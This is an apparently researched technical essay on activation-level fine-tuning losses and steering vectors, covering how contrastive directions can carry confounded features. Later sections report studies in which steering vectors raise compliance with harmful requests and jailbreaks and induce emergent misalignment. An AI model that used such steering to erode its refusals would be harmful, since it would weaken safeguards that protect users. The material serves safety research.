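# Activation-level losses in fine-tuning, and whether steering-derived targets capture the intended feature

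## Activations, steering vectors and combined training losses

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on text prompts paired with the answers they want, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. An activation-level loss adds a penalty on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The target for the activations often comes from a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to the activations while the model runs. By training the weights toward this target, developers try to make the change in behaviour persist without the vector.

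Much of the effect of training then depends on what the vector represents. An "honesty" vector extracted from examples of honest and dishonest answers may represent honesty or something that happened to accompany the honest answers, such as a cautious tone. The training loss can fall just as smoothly in either case.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the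 residual stream: at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in one line, for the stream r at layer ℓ and token t:

rₗ₊₁(t) = rₗ(t) + Attnₗ(rₗ)ₜ + MLPₗ(rₗ(t))

The equation is simplified, since real layers also normalise their inputs, but it shows why steering can work. A vector added at layer 13 stays in the stream and reaches every later layer, unless one of those layers cancels it. The stream also has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers looking for a concept in the stream therefore have reason to consider directions, which may span thousands of coordinates, and not only single coordinates.

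After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. In the formulas below, h is the residual-stream activation at a chosen layer and token, and d is its number of coordinates.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

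Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict a given answer, token by token. In the form that Hu, Shen and colleagues give in *LoRA* (2021), training maximises the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt x and the answer tokens before it. With the sign turned round, so that lower is better, this is the cross-entropy loss:

L_SFT = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the cross-entropy loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so the tokens that the model predicted poorly have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two models with quite different activations get the same loss if they give the answer the same probability. An activation-level loss can distinguish between them.

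Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output for an input x becomes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together have 65,536 parameters, about 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W₀. Hu and colleagues used LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

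B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Removing BA recovers that model, so an activation-level loss can use one copy of the weights to compute both the activations being trained and the frozen reference activations.

### From contrastive pairs to a steering vector

The most common recipe for a steering vector is a subtraction. A researcher collects contrastive pairs, inputs or answers meant to differ only in the trait of interest, runs the model on both members of each pair, and averages the differences between their activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The two members of the pair contain the same question and differ in the final letter,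 which picks either the answer that shows the trait (here corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction) or the opposite one. With N questions pᵢ, trait-showing letters cᵢ⁺ and opposite letters cᵢ⁻, the mean-difference direction at the chosen layer is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the question contributes equally to both. The difference should contain the trait, along with anything else that separates the two sets of answers.

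To steer, the researcher replaces h with h + αv while the model generates text. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with α = 1 and fell to 0.45 with α = −1. Steering had much less effect on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Large coefficients also made the model's free text worse, which limits how large α can be in practice.

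Other ways of building a steering vector also subtract activations, but they use different ones. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) takes the activation at the last token of each input. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares two models instead of two texts. It runs a base model and a fine-tuned version of it on the same prompts, and averages the difference in their activations over token positions, then over prompts.

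All of this assumes that concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies on a weaker premise, that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to have predictable effects. It does not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. The weaker premise is enough for steering, but using a direction in a training loss also requires knowing which concept it represents, and a predictable effect on behaviour does not establish that.

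### The combined objective

A developer who wants both the right answers and particular activations adds the two losses:

L = L_SFT + λ·L_act

L_act measures how far the activations are from their target, and λ sets the weight of that distance in the combined loss. The formula does not specify many details.

Gradients from L_act at layer ℓ reach only that layer and the ones before it, whereas gradients from L_SFT can reach every layer. If the two losses conflict, the layers above ℓ can therefore learn to give the old answers from the shifted activations, so that L_act falls but behaviour doesn't change. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the layer where the loss is applied separately from the set of layers that training updates.

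The steering site within a layer also matters. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, compared steering the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream with steering the stream afterwards. Steering the MLP's output cannot change what bypasses the MLP. By their measurements, it covers at most about 70 per cent of what fine-tuning changes in a layer's output, and only about 40 per cent in some layers.

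Token positions raise a similar problem. Panickssery and colleagues computed their vector at a single position, the answer letter, and applied it at all later ones. A loss that applies the vector this way trains the model to shift its activations identically on a comma and on the word that decides whether a sentence is true. Restricting the loss to a few positions avoids this but leaves the activations elsewhere unconstrained.

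The last choice about the form of the loss is the distance measure. In the table, h and p are the activation and output distribution of the model being trained, h₀ is the frozen original model's activation on the same text, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and q is a target distribution.

| Family | L_act | What the loss leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error to a target activation | ‖h − g‖², for example with g = h₀ + αv | Nothing: all d coordinates have to match |
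| Cosine similarity to a direction | 1 − cos(h, v) | The length of h |
| Penalty on projection | (h·v̂ − c)², with c = 0 to suppress the trait | Every direction at right angles to v |
| Divergence between distributions | KL(q ‖ p) | Any activations that produce the same output probabilities |

Squared error does more than its formula suggests at first sight. Let u = h − h₀ be the change that training has made to the activation so far, and split it into the part along v and the part at right angles to v, written u⊥. Then

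‖h − (h₀ + αv)‖² = (u·v̂ − α‖v‖)² + ‖u⊥‖²

The first term pulls the projection towards its target. The second penalises every other change to the activation, including changes the model may need in order to learn the SFT answers. A projection penalty keeps only the first term, so it interferes less with SFT but also protects less of the original model. At the start of training, when u = 0, the gradient of the squared error lies exactly along v, so it pushes equally hard on the intended and unintended parts of v.

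A cosine similarity of one between h and v would require the entire activation to point along v, leaving no room for information about the text. Applying the cosine to the change u is more sensible, but u is zero at the start of training, where the cosine is undefined.

Activation-level losses became familiar in 2024 through two safety methods. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation rerouting, which trains LoRA matrices to make activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original model's, while a second loss term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. RMU, an unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. An earlier version used a "novice minus expert" steering vector, which the researchers replaced after finding that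 the method worked by increasing the norm of the activations and that the vector's direction did not contribute.

RMU uses one fixed point as the target for every token. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) observes that this collapses the activations on the text to be forgotten into that point. The target in the squared-error row, h₀ + αv, includes the original activation h₀, so it moves each activation by the same amount and preserves the differences between tokens.

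The weight λ sets the balance between the SFT loss and L_act. Suppose the activation h is one-dimensional, the SFT loss is (h − a)², and L_act is (h − g)². SFT alone would settle at a, while the combined loss is lowest at h = (a + λg)/(1 + λ). This is halfway from a to g for λ = 1 and nine tenths of the way for λ = 9. Real losses have more complicated shapes, but they lead to the same kind of compromise.

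A loss weight means little without knowing how the loss is scaled. With 4,096 coordinates and a typical gap of 0.1 in each, the squared error is about 41 when summed over coordinates and 0.01 when averaged, while the cross-entropy of a single token is usually a few units at most. The weights also vary widely within one method. RMU balances two activation terms and has no SFT term, and its researchers set the weight on the term that preserves harmless text to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. The coefficient that scales the random target was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two. Zou and colleagues changed the weights during training, lowering the weight on the rerouting term from its full value to half and raising the weight on the preserving term from zero to the same half.

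### KL divergence and squared distance

The last row of the table uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. For q = (0.9, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and with the two swapped it is 0.51. The cross-entropy loss in SFT is the special case where q puts all its probability on the correct token, which reduces the formula to −log p for that token.

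Both arguments of the KL divergence must be probability distributions, with non-negative entries that sum to one. An activation is a list of real numbers that can be negative, so it does not qualify. Developers therefore usually compute the divergence on the model's outputs, after the softmax. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for example, keeps a model's behaviour on harmless text close to that of a frozen reference by penalising either the KL divergence between their output distributions or the squared error between their log-probabilities. Such a loss can incorporate a steering vector by taking its target distribution from a steered teacher, which is a frozen copy of the model that runs with the vector added.

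One can still apply the KL divergence to activations by treating each activation as the centre of a probability distribution. The simplest choice is a Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. Take q with centre g and p with centre h. Their normalising constants are equal and cancel, which leaves

log q(x) − log p(x) = (‖x − h‖² − ‖x − g‖²) / 2σ²

The divergence is the average of this quantity over points x drawn from q. Write such a point as x = g + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero. Then ‖x − g‖² = ‖ε‖², and ‖x − h‖² = ‖ε‖² + 2ε·(g − h) + ‖g − h‖². The ‖ε‖² terms cancel in the subtraction, the middle term averages to zero, and what remains is

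KL(q ‖ p) = ‖g − h‖² / 2σ²

If we assume equal noise in all directions, the squared error in the first row of the table is already a KL divergence, up to a constant factor of 1/(2σ²). This factor scales the loss just as λ does, so calling it a "KL loss on activations" doesn't change the loss. The equal-noise assumption is crude. If the variance differs between directions, the correct formula divides each squared difference by twice the variance in that direction. Language models tend to have a few directions in which activations are far larger than elsewhere, and differences along those directions can dominate a plain squared error even when they have little to do with the trait.

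### Why train on internals at all

A developer who wants honest answers could train the model on honest answers. Better examples or a better reward would address the behaviour directly, without relying on steering vectors chosen by a rule of thumb. Much of the history of machine learning supports this approach, since methods that learn from more data have tended to overtake methods that rely on hand-made structure.

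Training on a model's activations can be useful because it is difficult to specify the desired behavior through data alone. For example, honest answers are easy to collect when someone knows the truth but hard to collect when nobody does, which is also when honesty would be most valuable. During pretraining, a model forms representations of many concepts. If one of these is close to the concept the developer has in mind, a direction in activation space may specify it more precisely than thousands of examples, which a model can fit in more than one way.

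Contrastive pairs can also be used directly as fine-tuning data. A mean difference may have far fewer ways to go wrong, because it yields one direction at one layer, whereas fine-tuning on the same pairs can alter billions of weights. Panickssery and colleagues compared the two methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Fine-tuning on their multiple-choice questions reached high accuracy on held-out questions of the same format. For sycophancy, though, only the effect of steering carried over to open-ended questions. On three of the seven behaviours they tested, steering moved the fine-tuned model further in both directions, but adding the refusal vector to the fine-tuned model made it refuse less. These results are encouraging for steering, but they come from one small model and one training recipe, and the vectors were added at run time rather than used as training targets.

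Zou and colleagues found that, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a condition without any attack, Mistral-7B complied with harmful requests 76.7 per cent of the time before it was trained with rerouting and 9.8 per cent afterwards. A Mistral model that had instead gone through adversarial training to withstand known attacks complied 31.7 per cent of the time and lost more of its conversational quality. A loss on activations can evidently achieve things that have been hard to achieve by training on outputs. But rerouting only pushes activations away from where they were, without having to identify a direction for harmfulness, so its success is little evidence about losses that depend on one.

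*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that steering and fine-tuning together can outperform either alone, but this gives little support for combining their training losses. The gain arises because the two methods can express different functions. A layer's output is its input plus a computed term, and fine-tuning that layer changes only the computed term, while steering shifts the whole sum. A model trained with an activation-level loss runs without an added vector, so whatever it has learned has to fit into its weights, as with ordinary SFT.

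The objection is therefore still partly valid. Developers who train on behaviour can read the training answers and judge whether they show the right thing. They can't judge a vector of 4,096 numbers by reading it, so they need separate evidence of what it represents if they use it in a loss.

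## What a contrastive direction contains

A mean-difference direction contains the intended feature and anything else that differs on average between the two groups of examples. A case with only two features shows how this affects a training loss.

### Two features that occur together

Suppose that a model represents an intended feature a (honesty, say) and a correlated feature b (a cautious tone) along two orthogonal directions. Each feature is either +1 or −1, and the two agree in 90 per cent of the examples. A researcher sorts the examples by a. Among the honest answers, b is +1 nine times out of ten, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Among the dishonest answers its average is −0.8. In (a, b) coordinates, the mean difference is

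v = (1, 0.8) − (−1, −0.8) = (2, 1.6)

The vector (2, 1.6) has length 2.56, so the unit direction is (0.78, 0.62) and its cosine similarity with a is 0.78. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a researcher who knew the true honesty direction would probably regard 0.78 as a success. Yet b supplies 39 per cent of the vector's squared length. More examples of the same kind would only make the estimate of (2, 1.6) more precise. If a and b agree in only 50 per cent of the examples, b averages zero in both groups and the mean difference is (2, 0), the intended direction.

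The consequences for training depend on the loss. As before, u is the change that training has made to the activation. With a steering coefficient α of 1, the steered target is u = (2, 1.6). The table gives two losses for four possible outcomes of training.

| Change u in (a, b) | Projection loss, (u·v̂ − 2.56)² | Squared error, ‖u − v‖² |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): only a moves | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| (3.28, 0): only a moves, and further | 0 | 4.20 |
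| (0, 4.10): only b moves | 0 | 10.25 |
| (2, 1.6): both move | 0 | 0 |

A loss on the projection alone is zero anywhere on the line 2u_a + 1.6u_b = 6.56, so training can satisfy it by making the model more cautious but no more honest. Where training ends up on that line depends on how easily the weights can move each feature. If both move equally easily and there is no other loss, gradient descent moves along v to (2, 1.6). If the same gradient moves b four times as far as a, training ends at about (0.92, 2.95), which is mostly caution. The SFT loss can also shift the result toward caution when its answers hold a in place.

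Squared error rules out moving only b, but it also penalises the outcome the developer wanted. Moving a by 2 and leaving b alone gives a loss of 2.56, and the loss reaches zero only if training installs both features in the proportions they had in the extraction data.

### How steering varies across inputs

Real extraction data contain far more than two features, and nobody knows the true directions, so researchers have audited steering vectors by their effects. In an early and influential audit, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets, most of them about a persona or an opinion, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two possible answers, and they measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other. They repeated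 this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

Earlier work had mostly reported averages, but Tan and colleagues measured steerability on individual inputs and found that it varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model towards the unwanted answer on nearly half of the inputs. In such a dataset, a loss that trains the model towards h₀ + αv on all inputs would train the unwanted answer about as often as the wanted one.

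Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The trait-showing answer could be option A or option B, and in many datasets it was also either "Yes" or "No". The researchers had randomised the letter and the Yes/No wording so that each combination was equally common, which should have made the letter average out, like b at 50 per cent agreement. Steerability still depended on both. A vector for one kind of corrigibility worked better when the trait-showing answer was B, while one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. These two factors explained much of the variance between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

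Two explanations for why balancing failed fit the results. The first is that the vector still contains a component for the letter. The letter cancels from the mean only if switching it changes the activation by the same amount in both halves of the data, so an unequal change would leave a remainder. The second is that the vector contains nothing about letters, but later layers respond to it differently depending on which letter holds the answer. A cleaner vector would fix the first problem but not the second, because a fixed shift of the activations would then be the wrong kind of intervention.

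Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or user prompt after extracting the vectors. Steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so vectors that worked in one setting usually worked in the other, though less well on average. Steerability in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77, despite their different sizes and training data. The researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, replicating a result on a second model is a weak check on the vector's content, since a feature correlated with the intended one in the data would be present both times.

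### What predicts reliability

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the activations that predict whether a steering vector will work. Braun used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other prompts. Steering lowered the score of the intended answer on about a third of all test prompts, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

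Two measures predicted how well steering worked. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the mean difference, which is the steering vector. When the pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel and the mean is short. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The second is separability, which Braun measured by projecting the activations onto the line through the two group means and dividing the distance between the means by the spread within the groups. Higher values of either measure went with larger effects and fewer inputs steered the wrong way.

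Both can be computed before training, so they are useful for discarding hopeless vectors. But they are weak evidence of whether the vector carries the intended feature, because they cannot distinguish a consistent confound from a consistent representation of the trait. In the two-feature example, if the researcher pairs honest and dishonest answers at random, the average directional agreement is 0.95 when a and b agree 90 per cent of the time. It falls to 0.85 when they agree 50 per cent of the time, even though the vector is then exactly right, because the difference in b varies more from pair to pair. If a and b always agree, every pair gives the same difference, (2, 2), and directional agreement reaches its maximum of 1, although half of the vector's squared length comes from the wrong feature.

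Braun also tried seven kinds of extraction prompt, some with explicit instructions to show or avoid the trait and some with worked examples. No kind was clearly better than the others. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind were generally hard to steer with all of them, so Braun infers that the main obstacle is how the model represents the behaviour, not how the prompts are worded. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as Braun acknowledges. All seven kinds also used the same underlying questions, so changing the prompt wording would not have removed any bias in those questions.

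### Classifier weights and mean differences

Instead of subtracting means, a researcher can train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart and use its weight vector w as the direction. The two methods generally give different directions. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the classifiers in Braun's thesis, has an explicit formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions along which the activations vary a lot within a group. If the activations within the groups vary equally in every direction, w points along the mean difference.

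In the two-feature example, this correction helps. If we add independent noise with variance 0.1 to both features, then within each group a has variance 0.1 and b has variance 0.46, because b disagrees with a in one example out of ten. The weights are then proportional to (2/0.1, 1.6/0.46), or about (20, 3.5), which has a cosine of 0.985 with a. The disagreements raise b's variance enough that the classifier gives it much less weight. Without any disagreements, the two features have the same variance and the same difference in means, so the classifier does no better than subtraction.

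However, a classifier can also put weight on something unrelated to the trait. Suppose one coordinate records the trait plus background fluctuation, and a second records only the fluctuation. The mean difference is (2, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to remove the fluctuation, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about brain imaging, where a classifier's large weights are easily mistaken for a map of the activity of interest. The weights specify how to read a feature out of the activations, which can differ from how the activations change with the feature, as given by the mean difference.

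A direction that classifies well may still be a poor target for a training loss. The model could satisfy a projection loss along (1, −1) by lowering the second coordinate without changing the trait. Braun's results also show that a trait can be readable from activations but hard to steer. In one hard-to-steer dataset, the two groups overlapped along the mean difference, yet linear discriminant analysis found a direction that separated them fully.

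### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that even if steering with a vector makes a model more honest, we cannot conclude that the vector represents honesty, because many other vectors would have had the same effect.

They call two vectors v and v′ observationally equivalent if adding either one, at any strength and on any prompt, gives the same outputs. A vector is identifiable if no vector other than its own multiples is equivalent to it. Let F be the function that the later layers compute from the activation h, with the output scores as its result, and let J(x) be the matrix of its derivatives on prompt x. For small steering strengths,

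F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJ(x)v

If v₀ is in the null space of J(x), meaning that J(x)v₀ = 0, then J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v, so v + v₀ has the same effect as v to first order. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions are equivalent to first order.

The paper assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that J(x) has rank of at least one, so that steering has some effect. These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that a suitable v₀ exists. J(x) has one row for each vocabulary item and one column for each activation coordinate. Since vocabularies are much larger than activations, J(x) could have full rank, and then its null space would contain only the zero vector. J(x) also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to be in the null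 space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the existence of a large null space by measuring how activations vary across 200 prompts. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, only 59 of 4,096 directions exceeded their threshold. But steering along a direction in which activations vary little may still have a large effect, and they concede that they haven't shown the space of low-variation directions to be the same as the null space.

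Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They added random vectors orthogonal to v and rated the generated text with classifiers for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. The average difference from steering with v alone was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. In a separate test, they measured changes in the output scores directly. Steering Qwen towards formality moved the scores a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of matched length moved them another 40.9. These added vectors were clearly not in the null space, although adding random vectors had changed the trait ratings little.

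The weaker conclusion may be more useful for choosing a training target. A test of the trait cannot distinguish v from v plus something the test doesn't measure. In the two-feature example, a test that scores only honesty gives (2, 0) and (2, 1.6) the same result. Braun found a similar pattern in practice. Vectors from different kinds of prompt performed about equally well on average, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Their effects on individual inputs were much less alike, and some were negatively correlated, so the vectors were not strictly equivalent and a more detailed test could distinguish them.

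If a vector contains a true null component, squared error trains the model to reproduce it, but a KL divergence from a steered teacher does not, because the teacher's output distribution is the same with or without that component. Neither loss removes a component like b that changes the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra constraints, such as sparsity or stability across varied environments, might make the direction identifiable, but did not test any.

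### Unintended effects on safety

Refusal of harmful requests is one of the few unintended features that researchers have looked for systematically. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built contrastive vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Depending on the trait, steering raised the compliance rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering towards self-awareness raised compliance from 4 to 42 per cent without a jailbreak, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80 per cent.

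It was hard to guess from a trait's name whether its steering vector would make jailbreaks more or less successful, but the vector's cosine similarity with a refusal direction predicted this well in most models. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Vectors pointing away from it made jailbreaks more successful. For a jailbreak that dictates the opening of the model's reply, cosine similarity explained at least 85 per cent of the variance in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

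Subtracting the refusal component from each vector helped much less than this correlation would suggest. It reduced the average change in success rate by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. Refusal may involve several directions, and later layers may also rebuild the removed component. In either case, a developer who finds that a steering vector overlaps with one known direction and subtracts the overlap would still have most of the problem.

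Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had much more success by learning which direction to remove. They searched for a direction whose removal restores refusals on harmful prompts. Removing it also had to keep outputs on prompts about the trait close to those of the original steered model, without increasing refusals on harmless prompts. The table gives the average jailbreak success rate in per cent.

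| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The steering effect largely survived, which is good evidence that much of the damage is separable from the trait. It is less clear that the method only isolates a harmful component. In both Qwen models, the edited vector brought the success rate below that of the unsteered model, so it must strengthen refusal as well as stop weakening it. The objective Li and Kasneci minimised rewards refusals above the original level. Their method also depends on knowing what to protect. They could supply harmful prompts because they already suspected a loss of refusals, but nobody can write prompts for a side effect they have not thought of.

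Vectors from fine-tuned models can have even broader content. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as code with security holes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a steering vector can produce it in a model without that training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, took steering vectors from the change in activations, and added them to the original model. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers to 23 per cent of the prompts in one safety benchmark and 35 per cent in another, up from zero in both. The fine-tuned model reached 20 and 29 per cent. The fine-tuned model's harmful answers also contained more stray programming content, so the vectors seem to have transferred the general tendency to do harm more strongly than the connection with code.

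As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with secure code, and the resulting vectors produced no harmful answers, so the effect probably doesn't come from fine-tuning on code in general. The comparison is imperfect because they did not scale the two sets of vectors to the same length. Both benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure a loss of refusals and leave out much of what people mean by broad misalignment. Even so, a developer who used these vectors as a training target for "insecure code" would instill much more than a tendency to write insecure code.

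### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions, called latents, correspond to recognisable concepts. If the intended and correlated features have separate latents, we might be able to keep the intended one and discard the other.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues automated a version of this. They passed the activations of both groups through an autoencoder, averaged each latent over each group, and kept the latents whose averages differed most. They set the rest to zero and reconstructed the activations before taking the mean difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 131,072 latents.

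Denoising the mean difference produced modest gains. With the best number of latents for each concept, steering success on 50 test prompts rose from 16 to 26 per cent for sycophancy and from 38 to 46 per cent for coordination with other AIs, but fell slightly for refusal. Choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results favours the denoised versions. The sample is also small, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points. Averaged over all six concepts, the ordinary mean difference succeeded on 19.7 per cent of prompts, while the denoised versions ranged from 19.0 to 23.3 per cent depending on how many latents the researchers kept.

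More fundamentally, the selection rule keeps any feature that differs enough between the two groups, whether or not it is the intended one. In the two-feature example, a differs by 2 and b by 1.6, so both would pass. Only features with small differences would drop out, and many of those differences are chance fluctuations, which a researcher can also reduce by collecting more pairs. In Braun's data, about 150 pairs were enough to give a stable vector for most datasets. This kind of denoising can therefore make a vector less noisy without making it more likely to represent the intended feature.

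A researcher could instead inspect the latents and delete the unwanted ones by hand, but this requires an accurate description of the vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that feeding a steering vector directly into an autoencoder can produce a badly misleading description. For a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B, the most active latent had a value of 95, but the same latent had a value of 89 when the input was a vector of zeros. Most of the description therefore came from constants built into the autoencoder. Developers train autoencoders on whole activations, and steering vectors are differences between activations, which are much shorter. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because subtraction has also removed components that are present in nearly every activation.

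A second problem is that autoencoders of this kind cannot give a latent a negative value, although a latent's contribution to the difference between two activations can be negative. Of the latents active on the contrastive prompts, 51 per cent were stronger on the prompts without the trait, so their contributions to the difference were negative. The autoencoder sets such latents to zero and may activate an unrelated latent that points in roughly the opposite direction.

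Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the two sets of activations first and subtracting afterwards, which avoids both problems but introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. Zhao and colleagues process the activations before subtracting, so the objection does not apply to their method. With either order, someone still has to decide which latents belong to the trait, for example that caution is not part of honesty, and the autoencoder has to have learned the two as separate latents. When it's possible to write new examples, collecting pairs in which caution varies independently of honesty is a more direct remedy.

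## Representation tuning: training an honesty direction into the weights

Honesty was one of the first traits researchers tried to train into a model's weights through its activations. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which trains LoRA matrices to bring the model's activations closer to those of a steered copy of the original model. *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) replaced that target with a single honesty direction and added a loss on the answer tokens.

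### LoRRA

LoRRA starts from ordinary questions and answers with no particular connection to honesty. For each one, the frozen model processes a plain prompt x, a version x⁺ with the instruction "Give a truthful answer", and a version x⁻ with "Give an untruthful answer". All three end with the same answer text. With h₀ for the frozen model's activation and h for that of the model in training, the loss at each target layer is

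c = h₀(x⁺) − h₀(x⁻)

L_act = ‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + αc + βv)‖

The loss covers only positions in the answer and has no SFT term. The vector v is an optional fixed steering vector, but the honesty experiments set its coefficient β to zero, so the target depended only on the contrast c, which differs for every example and token.

The researchers set α to 5, which puts the target far from the original activation. When they added c at run time instead, they used a coefficient of 0.25, although those shifts accumulate over several layers. Training lasted only 40 to 80 steps, so the target probably determined the direction of the change more than its final size.

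TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer incorrectly. LoRRA raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat's multiple-choice accuracy on it from 35.9 to 47.5 per cent. Adding a fixed steering vector at run time raised accuracy to 42.4 per cent. Adding c at run time raised it to 54.0 per cent, but took more than three times as much computation per answer. The three methods ranked in the same order on the 7-billion-parameter model. Training therefore captured much, but not all, of the effect of steering with c.

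TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, which is different from honesty. *Representation Engineering* explains that an honest model asserts what it believes, and the belief may be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by asking a model for its belief under a neutral prompt and then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. On this test, LoRRA raised honesty by 6.6 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 13.1 per cent in the 13-billion one. A system prompt asking for honest answers raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent respectively, so it isn't clear that training on activations achieved more than the prompt did.

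*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports a similar comparison on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. LoRRA-style training improved both models' honesty on MASK, but run-time steering spread smoothly over the layers improved it more, raising Llama's score from 20.8 to 38.0.

### The dual loss

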